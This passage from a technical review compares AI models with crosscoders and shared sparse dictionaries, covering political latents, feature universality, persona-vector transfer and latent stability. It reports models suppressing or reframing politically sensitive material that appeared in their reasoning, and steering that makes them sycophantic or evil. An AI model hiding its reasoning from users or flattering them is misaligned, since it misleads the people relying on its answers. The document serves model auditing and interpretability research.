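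Refusals are only part of the difference. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek returned an error or an empty response for only 12 of 646 politically sensitive topics. Much more often, its final answer omitted or reframed material, sometimes material that had appeared in its reasoning. A scale that counts only refusals would miss this, which is a good reason for the CCP scale to include propaganda, even though combining the two makes averages hard to interpret.

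*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty with ten items each in Chinese and English. All six Chinese models failed, and Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both languages. Chinese and Western models differed significantly. A score of zero in both languages is hard to attribute to chance, even on such a small test, but the scores depend on which answers the benchmark accepts on a disputed political question.

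The contrast is less complete in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which tested models with content from Wikipedia articles. DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of the time in English, compared with 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek refused some content about freedom of speech and political persecution in China, but an emulated version of ChatGPT also refused some content on sensitive Chinese subjects, including the one-child policy.

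These studies are relevant to the CCP latents but not to American exceptionalism. An equivalent check would be to ask unsteered Llama and Qwen the same questions about the United States, China and several other countries, and have people from different countries rate the answers. Claude rated both political latents in the steering experiments, and its ratings may reflect a particular standard of balance.

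### Where the features come from

The DFC cannot show why a model has a latent. Anthropic states that the behaviors could result from deliberate decisions by the developers or emerge unintentionally from the training data. This applies to the findings about both American and Chinese models.

Some of the models' answers hint at whether a behavior came from deliberate training or ordinary web data. GPT-OSS cites a policy when it refuses to reproduce lyrics, which suggests that OpenAI trained it to do so. Qwen's brief refusal to discuss 1989 also looks like a trained response, while its text on the Hong Kong anniversary reads like official announcements, which it could have learned from web data. Llama could have picked up claims of American superiority from the large amount of American text online, but the steering results don't favor this explanation over deliberate training.

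The alignment with the Chinese government in DeepSeek's 8B model could come from its Qwen base or from the R1-0528 reasoning text it was trained on. Earlier work cited in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* found much more censorship in older DeepSeek models built on Qwen, which could point to the base. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* found the Chinese government's position on Taiwan in the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 itself, so training on text from a model of that family could also have introduced the alignment.

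Steering the base version of Qwen3-8B with the CCP latent would help narrow this down. If the base model produces the same pro-government text, the association probably comes from pretraining. Chat training could still determine when Qwen uses it, since Kassem and colleagues found that base models can respond to latents for behaviors they don't normally show.

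## What shared latents say about universal features

Nine tenths of the latents in Jiralerspong and Bricken's DFC are shared. This raises the older question of whether language models that different companies train separately learn the same features. Researchers call the idea that they do feature universality. A well-known version, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, suggests that models trained on similar data may come to organize their representations in related ways. Researchers disagree about how far this convergence goes.

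The weaker form of universality is that two models represent the same concepts, however each of them stores them. The stronger form is that a simple map relates their directions, so that a single matrix $W$ turns every concept's direction in model A into its direction in model B, up to a scale factor $c_i$:

$$W d_i^A \approx c_i\, d_i^B \quad \text{for all } i$$

The weaker form can hold without the stronger one. Suppose A's direction for "puppy" is the sum of its directions for "dog" and "young". $W$ must send "puppy" to some combination of B's directions for "dog" and "young". If B has a separate, unrelated direction for "puppy", no matrix fits all three concepts, although both models represent all of them. An auditor could reuse descriptions of latents across models if the weaker form holds, and could also move steering vectors between models without any dictionary if the stronger form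 holds.

### How a shared latent can join unrelated directions

Jiralerspong and Bricken set the shared partition to 90 percent of the latents before training, so its size would be the same for any pair of models and is not evidence for either form.

A single shared latent is also weaker evidence than it looks. With everything else in the crosscoder held fixed, the best decoder vector for B is

$$d_i^B = \frac{\sum_t f_i(t)\, r_i^B(t)}{\sum_t f_i(t)^2}$$

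where $r_i^B(t)$ is the part of B's activation on token $t$ that the other latents leave over. This vector is nonzero whenever that remainder tends to point in a consistent direction on the tokens where the latent fires. The direction need not represent the same concept as A's.

For example, a latent might fire on chess openings because A has a direction for them. B might lack that direction but have one for strings of letters and digits such as "Nf3" and "e4". The latent would then have a long decoder vector in both models and a relative decoder norm near 0.5. Claude writes the latent's description from the texts that activate it, so the description would be "chess openings" for both models.

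The encoder doesn't prevent this, because it averages the two models' readings. A reading of 4 from model A and 0 from model B gives the same activation as a reading of 2 from each, so model A alone can determine when a shared latent fires.

### Encoding from one model alone

One way to test whether a latent is shared is to give the encoder only A's activations, record the tokens on which the latent fires, and repeat this with B's. If each model's activations alone make the latent fire on 1,000 tokens and 900 of them are the same, both models contain the signal. If B's alone make it fire on only 20, the latent may be exclusive to A.

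However, most crosscoders are not trained to work with one input missing. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain why this matters in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. They study a training method in which a small student model writes answers and a stronger teacher scores every token. Their crosscoders compare the student before training, the student after training and the teacher. They can't determine from the joint code which model makes a latent fire, and encoding one student with the other student's input left empty is unreliable. The two students' activations differ by only 7 to 12 percent of their length, so crosscoder training determines the sum of the two students' encoder matrices but leaves the difference close to its random starting values. When they encode one student alone, this random part is as large as the part that training determined.

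The swap readout puts the same student's activation into both student inputs and keeps the teacher's input fixed, so the undetermined difference cancels. This only works for nearly identical models, so it wouldn't help with Llama and Qwen.

Unrelated models have a milder version of the problem. If B's activations were an exact linear function of A's, $x^B = M x^A$, the encoder would compute

$$W^A x^A + W^B x^B = (W^A + W^B M)\, x^A$$

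and the reconstruction would depend only on the sum in brackets. One crosscoder could read a concept entirely from A and another could read half of it from each model, with the same error. A latent that stays silent when B is alone could therefore mean that B lacks the concept, or that training happened to rely on A. The closer two models are to the stronger form of universality, the harder it is to tell these apart. A latent that fires on the same tokens from either model alone is much easier to interpret.

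### Persona vectors from Llama to Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the shared partition by using it to translate steering vectors. They started with Llama persona vectors for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behavior. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait. Researchers find it by comparing a model's average activations when it displays the trait and when it doesn't. This method doesn't use a crosscoder, so the vectors are an independent test of the DFC.

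The translation of a Llama vector $v^A$ has three steps:

1. Find the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity with $v^A$. Call this set $S$ and the similarities $w_i$.
2. Average the same latents' Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by these similarities:

$$v^B = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_{i \in S} w_i}$$

3. Rescale the result to the length of $v^A$.

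The main example compares steered replies from Llama and Qwen. Both models become sycophantic, and the researchers describe the effect in Qwen as strikingly similar to the original one in Llama. They consider this strong evidence that the DFC has meaningfully aligned the two models' representations.

The persona vectors were not copies of existing latents. Their highest cosine similarities with any of the 131,072 Llama decoder vectors were 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. These values are low, but the best match among that many random directions would reach only about 0.07, so the closest latents are loosely related to the traits.

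It is unclear how much of a persona vector the translation preserves. Suppose all ten latents have a cosine of 0.25 with it. If their decoder vectors are at right angles to one another, the weighted average of the Llama vectors has a cosine of 0.79 with the persona vector. If they have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, as ten latents on one subject might, the average has a cosine of only 0.34 with the persona vector. Steering Llama itself with that average would be an easy check. If Llama doesn't become sycophantic, the ten latents don't carry the trait, and Qwen's response must have some other cause.

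Several other controls would make the result more convincing:

- **Other latents.** Researchers could steer Qwen with the average of ten random shared latents at the same length. If this also makes Qwen flatter its users, the choice of latents hardly matters.
- **A vector from Qwen.** They could compute a sycophancy vector directly in Qwen and compare its direction and its effect with those of the translated one.
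- **A plain linear map.** They could translate the persona vector with the stitching map from the exclusivity score. If the map does equally well, the transfer is evidence that the two spaces are linearly related, and the dictionary adds little.

Successful steering would also be stronger evidence for some of the three traits than for others. Chat models flatter people readily, so even fairly unspecific steering might produce sycophancy. Steering that merely damages the model will also make it state false things, which could be mistaken for hallucination. Evil behavior is the best test because Qwen rarely shows it without steering. But the latents closest to the evil vector include the jailbreak and sexual violence latents mentioned earlier, and a vector built from them might make Qwen write about cruelty without giving it a malicious character.

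The three translations use at most 30 of the 117,964 shared latents, so even with perfect controls they could show only that parts of the partition align, not what proportion of it does.

### Tied latents in a dense and a mixture-of-experts model

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* instead forced some latents to have the same direction in both models. The paper compares two five-layer models, one dense and one mixture-of-experts, with the same number of active parameters. Each was trained from scratch on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories.

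The researchers first trained a standard crosscoder on the output of the third layer. Many latents had long decoder vectors in both models, but the cosine similarity between the two vectors was near zero. They concluded from these low similarities that the standard objective overestimates shared structure. They may be right, but separately trained models have no common coordinates, so low cosine similarities between them are normal.

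They then tied the decoder vectors of some latents, as in the designated shared features design, and combined this with BatchTopK. Earlier work recommends a sparsity penalty for tied latents of 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one, but this led to too many active latents and poor reconstruction. They needed a ratio of about 0.7, and suggest that this is because the two models started from separate training runs. The final crosscoder explains about 87 percent of the variance. By decoder length, 82 percent of its latents are shared, 14 percent are specific to the dense model and 4 percent are specific to the mixture-of-experts model.

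The tied latents have a cosine of about 1 because they are tied. Most of the other shared latents don't have high cosines, and some have cosines close to −1. Values that close to −1 would be very unlikely if the two models' coordinates were unrelated and the latents' directions were unconstrained.

Tying may have produced these opposites. Suppose the direction for a concept is $(1, 0)$ in the dense model and $(0, 1)$ in the other. A tied latent must use the same direction in both, such as $(0.5, 0.5)$. A second latent can correct the error by adding $(0.5, -0.5)$ in the dense model and $(-0.5, 0.5)$ in the other. Its two directions have equal length and a cosine of −1, so it also counts as shared, and one shared concept is represented by two shared latents only because of tying.

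The researchers leave the question of what the latents represent to future work. Their result is a useful warning about method, but it adds little evidence that the two models learned the same concepts.

### One dictionary for four model families

*SharedSAE* trains its dictionary to encode from one model alone. The dictionary has 32,768 latents and covers four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. The paper extends Jiralerspong and Bricken's procedure to pair activations across all four tokenizers.

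For half of the training batches, all four models choose the 128 active latents together. If $a_m$ is the list of latent activations that model $m$'s encoder produces, the chosen set is

$$I = \text{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_{m} \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right)$$

Dividing by the length gives each model equal weight, even though typical activation lengths in the four models differ by up to three orders of magnitude. Without the division, Gemma alone supplied 93 percent of the total. For the other half of the batches, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four, so each encoder learns to select them without the others. The loss trains each model's code to reconstruct that model's activations and, after rescaling, those of the other three.

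The shared dictionary costs little in quality. With each model encoding alone, it explains 80.3 percent of the variance on average, against 83.1 percent for separate SAEs. The researchers then compared its latents across models, again with each model encoding alone. For comparison, they took separately trained SAEs and gave each latent its best-correlated partner in another model's SAE:

| Measure | Shared dictionary | Separate SAEs, matched afterwards |
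|---|---|---|
| Median correlation of a latent's activations in two models | 0.785 | 0.428 |
| Latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 86% | 35% |
| Overlap among a latent's 50 strongest tokens in two models | 31.5 | 13.5 |

On a typical token, all four models share 59 of the 128 latents that each selects, compared with about 3 expected by chance. This supports the weaker form of universality, since each model alone contains enough information to make the same latents fire.

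However, training rewards this agreement. In an earlier, smaller setup, removing the reward for reconstructing other models lowered the median correlation from 0.874 to 0.698 and the overlap among the strongest tokens in all four models from 20 to 10 of 50. Decoding one model's code with another's decoder stopped working almost completely. Much of the agreement on when latents fire therefore remains without that reward, although the joint selection still encourages it. The agreement also holds on Wikipedia, which the dictionary wasn't trained on, with a median correlation of 0.72.

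#### Adding new models

The researchers also attached new models to the finished dictionary. For Hunyuan-1.8B, from an unrelated laboratory, the dictionary explained 101 percent as much variance as a dedicated SAE. This is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems, because the new model gets its own encoder and decoder, trained from scratch. That gives the dictionary about as much freedom to fit the new model as a dedicated SAE would have.

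In a stricter version of the test, the original models alone determine which latents are active on each token, and the new model supplies only their strengths. The researchers left out each of the four models in turn and then added it in this way. Each reached 94 to 96 percent of the performance of its dedicated SAE. The latents that three models activate are evidently almost as useful for the fourth as the ones it would activate itself.

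#### Shared meaning and shared effects

Latents that fire on the same tokens may still do different things in each model. For each of 90 latents, the researchers had a separate description written from each of the four models' strongest examples and compared them. For 88 of the 90, all four descriptions were of the same concept. However, the 90 came from a pool made up mostly of latents selected because several models used them and their activations correlated well, so the result is encouraging for the best shared latents but doesn't show what a typical one is like.

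Another evaluation used 100 latents sampled by how often they fire. A single description of each latent was clear enough to use in only 10.6 percent of cases. Separate SAEs did no better, at 4 to 10 percent, so sharing the dictionary does not explain the low rate. The meaning of most latents still remains uncertain in all of the models.

The causal evidence is weaker than the evidence about when latents fire. The researchers added the same latent's direction to each model and looked at the 30 tokens that became more likely. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, against 0.00 for mismatched latents. The test compares tokens as strings, so it misses some real agreement, such as a geology latent that promotes English terms in Gemma and Chinese ones in Qwen. Scores for how much a latent contributes to the model's output correlated at 0.48 across models.

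Steering with 12 of the latents at normal strength raised the share of responses containing the intended concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. At twice that strength, the increase was 30 to 42 points, but the responses were clearly less coherent. The experiments also tested random latents of the same length, a control that the persona vectors lack, and these stayed within 4 points of the unsteered level at every strength. At twice the normal strength, the latents for geology and for text in capital letters worked in all four models, and those for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Latents for single tokens, such as the names of months, did not work at any strength.

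This pattern fits the chess example. A latent can detect the same text in several models even if its directions in some of them don't produce such text.

#### Universal sparse autoencoders and SPARC

Two earlier designs come from work on images and on images combined with text. In the universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) of Thasarathan and colleagues, a randomly chosen model encodes each batch and all models decode it. SPARC, from Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, sums the latent activations of all models and makes one selection from the sum. *SharedSAE* reports results for both on the same four language models, using its own implementation of USAE because no code was available.

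SPARC shows that selecting latents jointly can be misleading. The median correlation across models is 0.937 with joint selection across all four models, higher than for the SharedSAE dictionary, but drops to zero when latents are selected separately for each model. The joint value is high partly because the selection forces the latents to fire together.

The median of zero is also misleading because it includes thousands of latents that rarely fire. On a typical token, the four models select 49 of 128 latents in common. Gemma uses only 7,719 latents, while OLMo uses 31,097. Comparisons that include Gemma therefore cover only the smaller set of frequently used latents, and their median correlation is 0.74 to 0.77. USAE's median is also zero overall, but among its more frequent latents, 28 of the 50 strongest tokens overlap.

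In both designs, the agreement is mostly among latents that fire often. But the DFC's most interesting latents concern narrow subjects such as Falun Gong, where a joint dictionary has the fewest examples to align the models with.

### Direct maps between models

The evidence so far mainly concerns whether models represent the same concepts. Stitching tests the stronger form of universality more directly, since it measures how much a single affine map can transfer from one model to another.

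Chen and colleagues transferred SAEs from smaller to larger models by translating their weights. Starting from a transferred SAE reduced the compute needed to train one on the larger model by up to 50 percent. Translated linear probes and some translated steering vectors also recovered much of the performance of their counterparts trained directly on the target model. The researchers conclude that small and large models have similar representation spaces.

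Some kinds of features transferred better than others. Semantic features, which respond to meaning, behaved noticeably differently from structural features, which respond to the form of the text, and some specific classes of functional features kept their roles. An average transfer score can therefore hide which parts of two models match. The models also came from the same families, and a common tokenizer and similar training data should make a linear relationship between them more likely.

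For models from different families, *SharedSAE* fitted a regularized linear map between each pair of its four models. On average, the map explained 61.0 percent of the variance in the target model's activations. Translating through the shared latents explained 72.6 percent in the same version of the dictionary, and did better in all twelve directions. The comparison somewhat favors the dictionary, because its rescaling step uses information from the target model. Still, a linear map evidently relates a large part of what two unrelated models represent on the same text, and some of the rest seems to need more than a linear map.

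The decoder vectors are less closely related. SVCCA, a measure of common linear structure, gave a score of 0.34, against 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the pairing. A second measure, which compares how similar the latents are to one another within each model, gave 0.31 against 0.00. If two latents' directions are close together in one model, they therefore tend somewhat to be close together in the other. This is real geometric agreement across families, but it is far from the single map of the stronger form.

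One could run the same test on a DFC by fitting $W$ to the two decoder vectors of each of 100,000 shared latents and checking how well it predicts the Qwen vectors of the remaining 18,000 or so. The result would also help interpret the exclusivity score, because it would show how often a linear map fails on latents that are supposed to be shared.

### When two dictionaries of one model disagree

Before joint dictionaries, researchers compared models by training an SAE on each and pairing the latents whose activations correlated. Work from 2024 using this method matched only a minority of latents. This could be evidence that the models mostly learn different features, but SAE training might also have produced the unmatched latents.

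Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data and changed only the random seed, so differences between models could not affect the results. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the latents were shared between seeds. SAEs also learned different latents across seeds in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several SAE designs. SAEs with the L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than those with TopK, even at the same level of sparsity.

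If 70 percent of latents can lack a partner when both SAEs are trained on the same model, then an unmatched latent in a comparison of two models is weak evidence that the models differ. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. The DFC has a dictionary of the same size and uses a close relative of TopK, so there is reason to expect similar instability. The political latents also suggest this.

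*SharedSAE* allows a rough estimate of how much of the mismatch comes from the dictionaries. Matching separate SAEs from different models gave a median correlation of 0.45. Two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model with different seeds reached 0.77, which is roughly the ceiling for identical models. Matching the raw coordinates of the activations gave 0.14, which can serve as a floor. The correlation between different models is therefore about halfway from the floor to the ceiling. This estimate depends on a single pair of seeds, and the floor isn't quite comparable because it doesn't involve SAEs, but it is more informative than the 0.45 alone.

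The seed correlation of 0.77 is the typical strength of a latent's best match, while Paulo and Belrose's 30 percent is the share of latents that count as the same, so the two figures can differ without conflicting. The SAEs in *SharedSAE* are also four times smaller, and the matching allows several latents to be matched to the same partner.

#### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examines the latents that disappear when the seed changes. The stable latents carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Together, though, they fill roughly the same low-dimensional region of the activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. Each run divides that region up differently.

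For example, one run might describe a plane with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another with $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. Both pairs span the same plane, but no latent in one run has a cosine above 0.71 with any latent in the other, so a strict matching rule would match none of them. The paper confirms with synthetic data that this can happen even when the true features are known, because training can recover the plane but not the individual directions in it.

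Universality might therefore hold for regions of the activation space even when it fails for single latents. A joint dictionary avoids some of this problem because it has to divide up the space in a way that suits all of its models, but it cannot avoid the problem for exclusive latents. If Llama and Qwen both have such a plane, a DFC could describe it with one set of directions in Llama's exclusive partition and another in Qwen's, so each latent would look unique to its model.

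One could test this by applying the linear probe described earlier to whole groups of Qwen-exclusive latents. If Llama's activations predict a group well, the group isn't exclusive in any useful sense, even if none of its members has a counterpart among Llama's latents.

### How many latents belong to only one model

The methods broadly agree that separately trained models have a lot in common. They disagree widely about how much is left over:

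| Comparison | Latents specific to one model | How the method decides |
|---|---|---|
| DFC, Llama and Qwen | 10% | The researchers fix the number before training |
| Dense and mixture-of-experts model | 18% | Decoder length, with some latents tied |
| Yu and colleagues, 1.5B student and two 7B teachers | 42 and 30 latents specific to the teacher | More than half of the total decoder length |
| *SharedSAE*, four families | 24 latents, or 0.07% | Response of each model's encoder alone |

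The rows compare different models, but differences in method probably explain more of the spread. Yu and colleagues count a latent as the teacher's only if its teacher vector is stronger than the two students' vectors combined, after adjusting for the models' widths. A latent that is equally strong in both students must therefore be more than twice as strong in the teacher to qualify. The models they compare are also closely related, since all belong to the Qwen line.

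The 24 latents in *SharedSAE* remained after several checks. On a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents appeared to be used by a single model. On 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still did, 497 turned out to be shared, and the rest fired too rarely to classify. Among all the latents that looked specific on the larger sample, *SharedSAE* examined 66 whose activations hardly correlated across models or could not be compared. It removed the limit of 128 active latents and checked whether the other encoders responded to the same text. They responded clearly for 41 latents and weakly for one. Of the remaining 24, 21 belong to Gemma, whose activations have the most extreme scale.

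The four models may differ in more than 24 features. The loss rewards latents that help all models, so a feature that only one model has is less likely to get a latent, as in a standard crosscoder. The dictionary also leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained, and model-specific features could be concentrated there. The checks would still be useful for a DFC, because many latents that looked specific to one model turned out to be just rare, or had narrowly missed being selected in the others.

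### Different use of the same features

Models can behave differently even if they share nearly all of their features. Yu and colleagues found no latents that their student model gained or lost through training with a teacher. More than 98 percent of the student's frequently used latents fired at rates that changed by less than a fifth. But with one of the teachers, the latents that changed most included several for words at which a model's reasoning can continue in different ways. A latent for "Wait" fired 35 percent less often after training, and 34 percent less often in the teacher than in the original student.

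These shifts affect performance. In another experiment, the researchers first trained a student on a teacher's written answers, then used the earlier method. Its average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 22.0 percent, compared with 17.6 percent without the first step, although that step added no new latents. When the researchers applied the corresponding shifts to the weaker student's latents, without changing its weights, its accuracy came close to the stronger student's. Applying the same shifts to shuffled latents did not have this effect.

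In a DFC, such a difference would be in the shared partition, with decoder vectors of ordinary length in both models. To detect it, an auditor would have to measure how often each model uses each shared latent, which again requires encoders that work for one model at a time.
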